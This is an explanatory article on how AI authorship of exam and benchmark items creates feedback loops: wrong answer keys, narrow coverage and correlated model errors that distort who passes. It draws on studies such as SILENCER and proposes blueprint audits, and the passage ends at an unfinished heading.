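# Feedback loops when AI systems write the tests that certify people and models

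## What a test certifies and how AI authorship can create a loop

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write questions for licensing exams, college courses and benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. Suppose a health service wants to certify advisers on drug doses, both pharmacists and chatbots. A language model writes 100 questions and their answers, a second copy of the model reviews them, and every candidate who scores at least 70 receives a certificate. Eight of the answers are wrong, but the second copy approves them because it has the same training and makes the same mistakes. A pharmacist who knows the right answers to 74 of the questions, including those eight, scores 66 and fails. A third copy of the model takes the test, repeats the eight mistakes and gains a point for each.

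### The meaning of a score

Each of the 100 questions, together with its scoring rule, is an item. The items are meant to measure a construct, which is the knowledge, skill or tendency the test is about, in this case competence in dosing. A blueprint sets how much of the test goes to each part of the construct, say 30 items on doses for children and 20 on drug interactions. A person or program scores the responses against an answer key, which for a coding task may itself be a program that runs the candidate's code. The candidate passes if the score reaches the pass mark.

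Whether that decision is sound is a question of validity, the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of test scores. The usual reference in the United States is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the National Council on Measurement in Education, the American Psychological Association and the American Educational Research Association have published together since 1966. A joint committee is now revising the 2014 edition. That edition's opening chapter, *Validity*, applies the term to an interpretation of scores for a particular use and rejects the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect. Evidence that a mathematics test places students in the right course does not justify using the same scores to rate their teachers. By the same reasoning, certifying pharmacists and certifying chatbots are two uses of the dosing test,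 and each needs its own evidence.

Developers who want a mathematics test to determine entry to an advanced course would need evidence that the course requires certain skills, that the items cover those skills, that extraneous factors such as writing ability do not unduly affect the scores, and that high scorers go on to do better in the course. Strong evidence on one of these points does not make up for a gap in another, so a flawless answer key would not show that the dosing test covers dosing. The *Standards* call it construct underrepresentation when a test misses important parts of its construct (no items on children, for instance), and construct-irrelevant variance when something else affects the scores, such as wording so dense that the items measure reading. For a licensing exam, they suggest an outside check in which experts in the occupation sort the items into the facets of the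 work that matter for regulating it, and these or other experts judge whether the selection is representative.

Researchers who test AI models have borrowed the idea, though unevenly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured its construct, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

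### Difficulty and discrimination

Two statistics describe how a test item performs. Difficulty is how hard the item is for a given group. Its simplest measure is the share who answer correctly, so a high number means an easy item. Discrimination is how well the item separates strong test takers from weak ones. In this example, five people, listed in order of total score, answer three items, each scored 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it does not. The last column subtracts the share correct among the bottom two people from the share correct among the top two.

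| Item | Ana (best) | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eva (worst) | Share correct | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

Items A and B are equally difficult, but the best candidates get A right, while the worst get B right. An item like B is suspect because a wrong answer key is one common reason for that pattern. The eight faulty dosing items would probably look like B if well-prepared pharmacists tried them out. If only copies of the author model (the model that wrote the items) tried them out, the items would look like C and seem merely easy, because every copy would agree with the key.

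Larger studies fit a curve to each item. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used a common version in which a person of ability θ answers an item correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−α(θ − β))). The difficulty, β, is the ability at which a person has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and the discrimination, α, is how steeply that chance rises with ability. For a person one unit above the item's difficulty, the chance is 73% when α is 1 and 88% when α is 2.

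### The roles in making a test

A certification test involves eight roles: choosing the content, writing the items, keying the answers, reviewing the items, trying them out, taking the test, scoring it and using the results. Established exams spread these roles over many people, which gives each person a chance to catch what another missed. O'Connor (2025), in *An Assessment of the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the certification of clinical researchers, where volunteers draft the items, committee members edit and revise them, and psychometricians (measurement specialists) also take part. The Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy describes a similar process for licensing in *FSBPT's Next-Gen Credentialing AI, Human Oversight, and Content Creation*, and concedes that the collaboration is slow and expensive.

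A language model can take over most of these roles at once. Isley and colleagues generated ten-question exams for real college classes with o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. One call to the model wrote a question from the instructor's materials, and another labelled it good or bad. Once there were 20 good questions, a final round of judging checked the answer key, dropped questions where the judge and the question-writing call disagreed on the answer, and kept the ten that the judge rated hardest. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) went further in *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* with BenchHarness, a system that turns a plain-language request into a finished benchmark. They built 16 benchmarks of 200 items each using OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol.

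| Role | College exams (Isley and colleagues) | BenchHarness (Xiong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing content | o3-mini, from course materials | GPT-6.1-Sol, from a user's request |
| Writing | o3-mini | GPT-6.1-Sol, from existing datasets |
| Keying | o3-mini | GPT-6.1-Sol, drawing on existing annotations |
| Reviewing | o3-mini | GPT-6.1-Sol; then people, and two AI judges including GPT-6.1-Sol |
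| Trying out | No formal trial before the exam | A model's answers can guide a further round of items |
| Taking | 1,208 students | Models from several developers, GPT-6.1-Sol included |
| Scoring | Comparison with the key | Comparison with the key |
| Using the results | Researchers, to assess the items | Researchers, to compare models; the system itself, to write harder items |

A feedback loop arises when one AI system or a group of closely related systems fills roles meant to check each other, or when test results influence the AI that wrote the test. Models are related if they share a developer, training data or a teacher model (a model whose outputs they learned from). Three such loops should be considered separately because they distort scores in different ways and require different evidence.

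### The author takes its own test

A model that answers its own questions has an advantage wherever its answer key is wrong. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured this advantage with seven models that each wrote a test and took all the others. They divided each model's accuracy on its own test by the reference models' average accuracy on that test, to adjust for difficulty, and then subtracted the same ratio on a human-written benchmark. The difference is self-bias, the amount by which a test overstates the performance of the model that wrote it. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, so a model with average accuracy on the human-written benchmark would score about 10% above average on its own mathematics test.

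To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues had each model write the answer key for mathematics questions that people had written. This alone inflated the model's relative score by 0.092. A model's choice of subject matter added only 0.025 and its wording 0.021, although o3-mini replaced the human annotators for subject matter. Most of the overstatement therefore came from the mechanism in the dosing example, in which the same mistake appears in both the key and the answer.

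A model's high score on a test it wrote does not prove self-bias, however. GPT-6.1-Sol came first or tied for first on six of the seven image-and-text benchmarks that it built for Xiong and colleagues, but it may have been the strongest model they tested. Distinguishing self-bias from greater ability requires an outside standard, such as test items or answer keys that people produced without AI.

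### The author checks its own test

In this loop, a copy of the model that wrote the test also reviews it, so the weakness is in the review, whoever the candidate is. The second copy can remove an error only if it doesn't make the same one, and if it does, the agreement between the copies can look like confirmation. In the exams of Isley and colleagues, o3-mini wrote the questions, served as the AI judge and checked the answer keys. The exams still performed well. Student responses showed that the questions were somewhat easier than expert-written ones from an Advanced Placement statistics exam (a standardised American test for school students seeking college credit) and somewhat better at separating strong students from weak ones.

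That result counts against the idea that a closed review must produce a bad test. But the evidence came from students' answers, which no copy of o3-mini could have supplied. The comparison was also loose, because the expert questions covered only statistics, a different group of 478 students answered them, and classes were not randomly assigned to one kind of exam. Measuring the questions' difficulty and discrimination also can't reveal a topic that the model never asked about.

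Human reviewers may also not be fully independent of the test's author. Human reviewers of BenchHarness found 98.2% of its items correct, but GPT-6.1-Sol helped them check the answers.

### Results train the next author or the next candidates

Test results can also shape later test items. BenchHarness includes an optional step in which an agent compares a tested model's wrong answers with its correct answers to similar items, then writes guidance for new items. The same model is then retested on those items. The new items may probe a real weakness more closely, but they also make the benchmark partly specific to the one model whose failures guided it. The college exams used a smaller loop of this kind. Up to five "good" and five "bad" questions went back into the author's prompt, so the judge's judgments influenced what the author wrote next.

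A longer loop runs through training. If developers train a new model on a test's items or scores, and that model later writes or reviews the next test, an early omission can persist without anyone having chosen it. The same concern applies to model-written evaluations, which are tests of a model's behaviour whose questions or scenarios a model wrote.

### When the candidate is a person

A person does not share the author's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. So people do not automatically repeat the author's mistakes, and a wrong answer key tends to hurt the well-informed candidate, as it hurt the pharmacist. Results from Spain suggest how far people and models differ as test takers. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, gave 12 model configurations the January 2026 entrance exams for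 specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best configuration answered 94.8% of 839 items correctly. But when the researchers ranked the items by how many people got each one right, and again by how many configurations did, the two rankings correlated at only 0.40, where 1 would mean identical orders.

Part of the gap is a ceiling effect, since all 12 configurations answered about four fifths of the items correctly and so differed on few of them. A simulation that treated the models as uniformly stronger candidates on a single difficulty scale still predicted 0.63. After adjusting for how plausible the options were, the researchers also found no special tendency for the models' errors to fall on the wrong option people chose most often. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón conclude that a model's score is not equivalent evidence of human competence, but that their findings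 do not invalidate the exams for human candidates.

People may, however, study with the same model that wrote their exam. FSBPT describes chatbots that play patients for physical therapy students and tools that let students compare several models' approaches to a case, and warns that students often lack the expertise to notice a misleading answer. Such practice can affect exam results. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence based clinical exam training*, summarises a study by Lavigne and colleagues in which medical students with access to an AI training platform scored higher on a standardised clinical exam than a control group. The higher scores may well reflect better skills, and nothing in the summary suggests that the platform's model also wrote the exam. If one model both tutored candidates and wrote their exam, the pharmacist in the opening example could learn the eight wrong doses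 while revising, match the answer key on all eight, become certified, and then use those doses in practice.

### From templates to whole items

Test developers wanted machines to write items long before language models could, largely because of cost. *A review of automatic item generation techniques leveraging large language models* (Tan, Armoush and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2010 estimate that a single item for a high-stakes exam can cost up to $2,000. The most widely used early method relied on templates. Experts mapped the knowledge that a problem required and wrote an item model with slots for a program to fill. Isley and colleagues give the simplest case, "a + b = ?", where the program replaces the letters with numbers. Medical licensing exams adopted the method. Its errors were comparatively easy to trace, because people had vetted the template and a rule could calculate the correct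 answer.

According to FSBPT, experiments with early generative models began in the 2010s, but they required technical expertise and few organisations took them up. Tan and colleagues reviewed 60 studies of item generation with language models, up to August 2023. Two were from 2019 and 33 from 2022. Many of the 60 did not report how the items performed as measurements. The move to language models also removed a safeguard, because a model that writes a whole item usually produces the question, wrong options and answer key from the same learned patterns.

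Developers can have AI write only part of an item. FSBPT suggests that an expert write the question and correct answer and a model write only the wrong options. *Using Generative AI for Item Development* (2025), from the American Institutes for Research (AIR), places prompt design within a longer process that starts with choosing the construct and continues with content checks and psychometric evaluation.

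### How common AI authorship is

The evidence for exams is thin, but it suggests that AI use is growing. In a survey for the e-Assessment Association's *AI in Assessment* (2026), 44.4% of organisations used AI in assessment and another 43.1% planned to, mainly for item generation and marking. About half of the 145 responses apparently came from technology vendors, so these percentages seem to be based on about 72 organisations, and 68.8% of the users said they were just starting out. ETS, the American testing company, saw credentialing bodies move in 2025 from trying AI on practice items towards piloting it for operational exam content. The California bar exam of February 2025 included AI-assisted questions. In April 2025, the National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA, 2025) issued guidance on how certification programmes could use AI and still comply with its standards.

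The figures for AI benchmarks are much firmer. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from 2018 to 2024 and found items generated by language models in 31.2% of them. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) mapped 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a benchmark or similar resource. Model-generated material appeared in 15.6% of papers from 2022, 49.5% from 2024 and 51.3% from January to August 2026, so the share has levelled off at about half. Scoring by language models is still spreading, from 25.8% of papers in the first eight months of 2024 to 40.3% in the same months of 2026, while direct human judging fell from 9.8% to 4.7%.

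The share of papers with both model-generated material and model scoring rose from 16.8% to 25.3% over the same two years. Of the papers with that combination from 2022 onwards, 77.3% also used human or real-world material and 61.7% also used another scoring method. A language model also assigned Wang's design labels, and their accuracy was not measured because the manual check of 100 papers tested only whether they belonged in the collection. Wang cautions that the labels cannot establish a self-evaluation loop, since they describe whole papers and do not identify which model did what, so the number of benchmarks that contain such a loop remains unknown.

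## Deciding what the test covers and writing the items

The psychologist Samuel Messick described two main threats to a test's validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure, and construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something else affects the scores. A model that drafts items can cause both even if every item is factually correct.

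### What models leave out

Models tend to keep writing the same kind of item unless someone asks for a different kind. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares mathematics problems from six models with problems that people wrote. Plain computation made up about 49% of the human problems and 81% of those that models wrote from a direct request. Tasks that require students to analyse something, or to connect ideas, each made up less than 1% of the models' problems. The models' problems were also more alike, scoring 73% to 136% higher than the human problems on a measure of shared word sequences and 41% to 112% higher on a measure of similarity in meaning. The human problems are not ideal either, but a test developer who replaced them with the models' problems would get a noticeably narrower test.

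Topics can narrow in the same way. *Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions* (2026) studies questions used to check ontologies, which are formal maps of the concepts in a field. A model drafts these questions from a description of the field, much as it would draft exam items. OpenAI's model repeatedly wrote questions about a few core topics. Google's Gemini wrote varied questions in one field (an average similarity of 0.23) and repetitive ones in another (0.509), so a model's breadth in one subject is poor evidence of its breadth in another. The paper concludes that questions from a single model may not cover everything they should.

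Part of the problem comes from how researchers have used the models. In the 60 studies that Tan and colleagues reviewed, most items tested remembering or understanding, the two lowest levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a standard ranking of thinking skills. The higher levels are applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Only ten of the studies contained the word "validity". Tan and colleagues trace this to the field's origins in chatbot research. In 24 of the studies, researchers trained their models further on SQuAD, a set of Wikipedia passages with comprehension questions.

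Newer models can write more demanding items on request. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating cognitive depth of AI-generated multiple-choice questions with Bloom’s Taxonomy*, had five models, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, write 300 questions from an anatomy textbook, spread across Bloom's levels. Two raters scored how well the questions fitted each level. For every model, the median score was above 4 out of 5 at all levels except analysing. Models therefore seem to write few judgement items by default, rather than because they can't write more. Raters can be too generous, though, because a question that seems to require evaluation only tests memory if the textbook has already made the judgement.

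### How an omission changes who passes

Suppose the dosing test has 100 items, and its blueprint also divides them by kind of task. The author model writes too many calculations and too few items on judgement. Candidates X and Y have these strengths:

| Part of the test | Intended items | Items written | X, % correct | Y, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating a dose | 40 | 50 | 70 | 80 |
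| Recalling limits and rules | 40 | 45 | 70 | 80 |
| Judging when the usual dose is wrong | 20 | 5 | 95 | 30 |
| **Total with the intended weights** | | | **75** | **70** |
| **Total on the items written** | | | **71.25** | **77.5** |

With a pass mark of 72, the intended test certifies X and fails Y. The test as written fails X and certifies Y, an adviser who misses most of the cases in which the usual dose would do harm.

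The size of the error depends on how uneven a candidate's scores are. The model moved 15 points of weight from judgement to the other two parts, so each candidate's total changes by 0.15 times their score on those parts minus their score on judgement. For X that is 0.15 × (70 − 95) = −3.75, and for Y it is 0.15 × (80 − 30) = +7.5. A candidate who scored equally on every part would get the same total on either test, so a trial with such candidates would not expose the problem.

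### Features that should not count

Irrelevant features can enter a test through its style. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The average distance in meaning between two essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models, but the average distance in style was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. If model-written items show the same pattern, a test could cover many subjects in a single style, which would favor candidates used to that style.

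Human test writers also have their own style. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), 25 students on an operating systems course did worse on exam questions written with AI help than on questions their instructor wrote alone. The paper suggests that the students' familiarity with the instructor's style may have made a difference. If so, the AI-aided questions might have been the fairer measure of what the students knew about operating systems.

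Answer options can also give the answer away. *Testing Academic Language Proficiency* (Cushing, 2025) examined sample items from the Duolingo English Test, a roughly one-hour online exam accepted by more than 5,900 academic programmes. Candidates could answer many listening items by reading the scenario and eliminating implausible options. In the reading task, they could easily discount many wrong options without reading the passage. Scores on such items partly reflect test-taking skill.

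Splitting the work into steps seems to produce better items. *Cognitively Diverse Multiple-Choice Question Generation* (2026) compares 100 items that GPT-5 wrote alone with 100 that several AI agents wrote together. The agents' wrong options were rated more plausible (3.17 against 2.63 on average), and their items kept closer to the topic.

### From specification to finished item

Item writing begins with a specification, which describes what an item of a given type should measure and look like. At Duolingo, language-testing specialists design every task type themselves, according to *Duolingo English Test* (Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025). They try out several versions on volunteers from the practice test and record some of the volunteers thinking aloud, to see whether the task uses the same mental processes as real reading or listening. Once the design is final, a model can generate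 hundreds or thousands of items for it.

A test can measure only the skills its specification includes tasks for, however many items are written. Attali, Runge and colleagues (2022) describe in *The interactive reading task* how Duolingo built its reading task with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They matched each question type to an ability. For example, filling in missing words tests vocabulary and grammar, and choosing a missing sentence tests awareness of how a text is organised. They left synthesis and critical reading to future question types. They also had to choose formats that a machine could generate and score.

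Cushing argues that this commitment to automation limits how fully the test can represent academic English. Writing tasks of five minutes or less leave little time to plan or revise, and none requires candidates to combine academic texts with their own ideas. Cushing's report comes from ETS, whose TOEFL exam competes with Duolingo's, and relies on public documents and sample items. Its point about length is easy to confirm, however, because Attali and colleagues kept only passages of 100 to 175 words, which are too short to show whether a student could follow a long chapter. This limitation matters more now that Naismith and colleagues list academic English among the things the test assesses.

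The source material determines which topics the model is given. The AI-aided questions in *LLMs in the Classroom* were closer to the course textbook than the instructor's own questions were. Using a textbook keeps items on the syllabus, but a subject it mentions only briefly will probably get few items. Attali and colleagues instead gave GPT-3 a topic for each passage, from a list of 270 drawn from common fields of university study and 45 categories of news. Such a list ensures that the passages vary in topic, and anyone can check it for gaps.

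Developers then usually add examples and write the prompt, which is the model's instructions. A prompt can name the content and the level of thinking or leave the model to infer them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Creation*, tried both approaches with six models and 20,700 questions. Naming the topic and the Bloom level cut repetition by 24.45% for one small model and raised the share of higher-order questions by 11.53% for another. Three older OpenAI models judged the questions, so part of the gain may reflect what AI judges count as higher-order thinking. Examples can also mislead the model. Wang and colleagues show a generated question that borrows the wording of an expert's example but misses the intended topic.

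A prompt for parallel versions of one exam must also specify what may change. In *AI-Assisted Exam Variant Generation*, Burke (2025) separated features that affect difficulty, such as the range of data to analyse, from surface details, such as the name of a city. Burke fixed the features that affect difficulty before asking OpenAI's o4-mini-high for new versions of two business exams. The drafts still needed work because some gave vague periods where students needed exact dates, and others set thresholds that left no data to analyse.

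Drafting often produces far more text than a test can use, and the filters that reduce it also affect what the test covers. Attali and colleagues generated over 14,000 passages and dropped any with a sentence that the model rated as too improbable. They measured this by averaging −log *p* over the words in a sentence, where *p* is the probability the model gives each word given all the text before it. Nonsense scores high on this measure, but an original thought can too, so the filter makes passages more coherent and perhaps more alike.

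Human revision is the last step. Duolingo's reviewers kept 454 passages from a sample of 789. Reviewers who reject mainly the ambitious items will unintentionally narrow a test further unless they know which part of the blueprint each rejected item belonged to.

### The CILS writing tasks

Peri, Machetti and Masillo (2025), in *A Validation Study of AI-Generated Prompts in CILS*, followed this procedure for a certificate of Italian that the University for Foreigners of Siena has offered since 1993. They worked at B2, the minimum level for entry to Italian universities. The construct was already written down. Candidates write a description or story of 100 to 120 words and an email or letter of 50 to 80 words. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4 one task of each kind from an earlier exam, rules from the official descriptions of the level, and a list of taboo subjects such as crime, war and health.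 The model returned ten new tasks of each kind.

Seven experienced CILS item writers then picked out the suitable tasks, without knowing that AI had written all 20. All seven accepted one descriptive task, and none accepted another. One expert rejected all ten email tasks. Some objections were to language too advanced for the level, such as a gerund and the word *decano* (dean). One expert also thought the verb *parla* ("talk about") belonged in a speaking test. The human-written example given to ChatGPT-4 contains the same verb, so the model may have copied it.

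Next, 63 students at an Italian high school in Istanbul wrote answers to two human tasks and two AI tasks. Of those who gave valid ratings, 70.2% found one human task easy and 78.7% found the other easy, while 53.2% found one of the AI tasks difficult. The human descriptive task was about friendship, and its AI counterpart was about sport and teamwork in personal development. A student who has never played in a team may have little to say about that, however good their Italian, and the effect on their score would be construct-irrelevant variance.

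The comparison is weak evidence about AI authorship in general, because it used only one AI task of each kind, and the researchers had chosen the human tasks for their strong statistics in a real exam. The study by Peri and colleagues supports the modest conclusion that experts can find acceptable tasks among a model's drafts. The researchers did not analyse what the students wrote, so further research is needed to test whether those tasks draw out B2 writing.

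### The case for AI authors

People leave gaps in tests too, often because there are too few item writers. *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions* points out that medical specialty exams need many new questions every year and that busy clinicians are hard to recruit. The CILS centre reports the same shortage.

AI drafting lets experts spend their time on review. Attali and colleagues estimate that reviewing a passage with all its questions took about 15 minutes. For 789 passages, that is roughly 197 hours. The 454 passages that survived contained 5,246 scored blanks and questions, so each blank or question took a little over two minutes of review. That figure excludes engineering and trials, and a blank in a reading passage is far smaller than a full licensing item. Even so, a testing program with the same budget could add items on parts of a job that a small committee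 would never reach.

A large pool also makes leaked items less useful. If 200 items have leaked and each candidate receives 60 items drawn at random from the pool, a candidate will see an average of 12 leaked items when the pool holds 1,000, and 0.12 when it holds 100,000. Naismith and colleagues report that two sessions of the Duolingo test are unlikely to share any items. The advantage shrinks if the pool contains many near copies, because one leaked item then prepares a candidate for many others.

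A large pool can help with lopsided coverage. If only 5% of a pool of 100,000 items test judgement, there are still 5,000 of them, more than enough to give every candidate the intended 20. But this works only if someone has decided that each candidate should get 20 and knows which items really test judgement.

### Auditing coverage against a blueprint

People who know the job should settle the blueprint before any model drafts an item. If the author model also proposes the blueprint, its items will probably match it, and a count will show full coverage even if the blueprint is incomplete. For the dosing test, practising pharmacists could list what advisers do, how often they do it and how much harm a mistake causes, and then set the weights.

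People should also classify the finished items, without seeing the model's labels. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) examines 378 items that a model wrote and labelled easy, medium or hard. The labels followed text length and the Bloom level the model had assigned to the same item, with a correlation of 0.90. They were poor evidence of real difficulty, and students answered about 70% of the items they received without a single error. Human raters can be reasonably consistent. The two who worked for Nguyen and colleagues had an agreement of 0.74 to 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

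Auditors add up the differences between the intended and actual percentages, ignoring signs, and halve the sum. In the dosing example this gives (10 + 5 + 15) / 2 = 15, so 15% of the test is misallocated. No candidate's total can be off by more than this figure, so it is a convenient basis for a tolerance that the exam board sets in advance.

A similar check works for levels of thinking. Wang and colleagues number Bloom's levels from 1 to 6 and subtract the example question's level from the new question's level. An auditor can subtract the blueprint's level instead, so an item that should require evaluation (5) but tests only understanding (2) has a shift of −3. Wang and colleagues average the sizes of their shifts. An auditor should also keep the signs, because a consistent shift towards recall does more damage than shifts in both directions.

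Twenty judgement items cover little if they all concern kidney patients, so counting items can miss repetition. Similarity measures can flag likely duplicates for experts to read. Giving people the questions and options without the passage will expose clues of the kind Cushing found. An adaptive test chooses each item based on earlier answers, so the audit has to count the items each candidate receives. Duolingo sets a range for each task type, such as six to nine dictations per session.

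If the audit finds five judgement items where the blueprint requires 20, it is better for the exam board to write the 15 missing items than to scale every part back to its intended weight. Scaling would make each judgement item worth four points and each calculation only 0.8. That restores the totals of 75 and 70, but it makes the scores depend more on luck. A candidate who can answer 30% of judgement items has a 16% chance of getting at least three out of five right, but only a 0.5% chance of getting at least 12 out of 20.

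## Setting the answer key

As in the dosing example, a wrong answer key gives marks to the model that wrote it and denies them to a candidate who knows the right answer. If enough keys are wrong, a candidate who knows more than the model can score below it.

### How a wrong key can reverse a ranking

Suppose model A writes a 100-item test and gives the wrong answer for 10 items in the key. A and a rival model, B, then both take the test.

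| | A (author) | B (rival) |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 90 sound items | 87 | 84 |
| Right on the 10 miskeyed items | 1 | 8 |
| Matches the wrong key on those 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Makes some other error on those 10 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | **95** | **85** |
| **Truly right** | **88** | **92** |

B knows the answers to four more items than A but scores ten points lower. A candidate's score is their true total, plus the number of miskeyed items on which they matched the wrong key, minus the number of miskeyed items they answered correctly. A gains 8 − 1 = 7 points, and B loses 7.

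A human expert who gave B's answers would also score 85. With a pass mark of 90, the expert would fail and A would pass. Test-takers lose a point for each of the ten miskeyed items they answer correctly, so those who know more of them lose more, up to ten points.

Yuan and colleagues prove a general version of the author's advantage. If a model gives answer *y* with probability *p*(*y*), and its key and its later answer are independent draws, the two match with probability Σ *p*(*y*)². Suppose an item has two options, and one model picks the first option 80% of the time while another picks it 40% of the time. The models match their own keys 68% and 52% of the time, respectively, but each matches the other's key only 44% of the time. Averaged over a group of models, a model is at least as likely to match its own key as the key of a model chosen at random from the group. These probabilities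 don't depend on which option is correct, so a model's agreement with its own key is poor evidence that it knows the subject.

### The SILENCER experiments

Yuan and colleagues' measure of self-bias depends on a model's accuracy divided by the average accuracy of several reference models. If A and B from the example above are the reference models, their average is 90 under either key. A's ratio is 95/90 = 1.056 with the wrong key and 88/90 = 0.978 with the right one, so the wrong key inflates A's relative performance by 0.078.

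The seven models in the study included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since surpassed by newer models. Wrong answer keys were the main cause of their self-bias in both subjects. They made up 67% of the combined effects of keys, topic and style in mathematics, and 80% in language understanding. In mathematics the three effects add up to 0.137, more than the total self-bias of 0.103, so they evidently overlap. The figure for topic is the least certain because it relies on o3-mini instead of human annotators.

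The human-written tests were also flawed, because some models had apparently seen the questions in training. A statistical check flagged two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. Such models do unusually well on the human-written test, which lowers their measured self-bias. Their scores also raise the reference average, which increases the measured self-bias of the other models.

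### What the remedies fix

SILENCER is also the name of a procedure for reducing self-bias, and it has four parts:

- **Shared topic lists.** Every author model draws up a list of topics and question features, and each then writes from a list that combines them all.
- **Cross-paraphrasing.** A randomly chosen model rewords each question without changing its meaning.
- **Label calibration.** The author sees the other models' answers and reasoning, then decides the key again.
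- **Weighted ensemble.** The procedure pools the tests and takes more items from some authors than from others. An author's test gets more weight if it ranks the models in much the same way as the pooled test does. The procedure then recalculates the pooled results and the weights until they settle.

The researchers tried the parts separately and together. The figures below are average self-bias.

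| Version | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Shared topic lists only | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Cross-paraphrasing only | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| Label calibration only | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| All three, pooled equally | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| All three, weighted ensemble | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

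Across all the experiments, the correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and on human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The procedure requires about 30% more model usage.

Most of the improvement comes from pooling, which dilutes errors without correcting them. When seven authors contribute equally, each one's private mistakes affect only about a seventh of the items. The accuracy of the keys, as judged by o3-mini, rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. A test can therefore have almost no self-bias and still have about 11 wrong keys in every 100 items. That may be good enough for ranking models, since no author gains much over the others, but a pharmacist who knows the right answers would lose almost as many marks as before pooling.

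The weighting also can't detect a mistake that most of the authors share, because it uses the pooled test as the standard, and it needs a fair number of authors to work well. The correlation between the weights and the models' true self-bias was 0.948 with seven authors but only 0.453 with three.

### When a vote confirms a shared mistake

A simpler method is to have models answer each item several times and use the majority answer as the key. The cheapest version uses a single model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, in batches of 50 per question. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. That model dates from April 2025, and a current one would surely do better, but a majority vote can't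 correct a mistake that a model makes every time.

A consistent model isn't necessarily safe. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something, such as an example of a concept, and then to judge whether it met the original request. The models whose judgements best matched their own output also repeated more of the clinical mistakes that physicians had identified.

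Votes among different models should work better if the models make different mistakes, but often they make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. The researchers also used one model's answers as the key for all the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the key-setter and understated the accuracy of stronger ones, whose correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong.

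Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the benchmarks. When the official key is wrong, accurate models are all marked wrong for the same right answer, which would make them look especially prone to shared errors. But the pattern also appears on questions that specialists had checked one by one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while four models did better individually, the best scoring 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always match it.

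If *k* voters' errors have an average correlation of φ, the group carries as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent voters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent voters. The models' combined vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the low accuracy partly reflects questions without a clear answer.

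A vote gives no warning of an error when most of the models choose the same wrong answer. If their wrong answers differ, the exam board can at least see the disagreement. Kohli's figures include both cases. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. They split between two wrong answers on 22 of these and all chose the same wrong answer on the other 29. They were unanimous on 319 items in total, so a board that accepted every unanimous answer would have got about one in eleven of those keys wrong.

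A vote among models cannot produce an answer that none of them gives. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only about 2.3%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap suggests that comparing models two at a time can underestimate how often every model in a large panel fails on the same problem.

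### Choosing a second model

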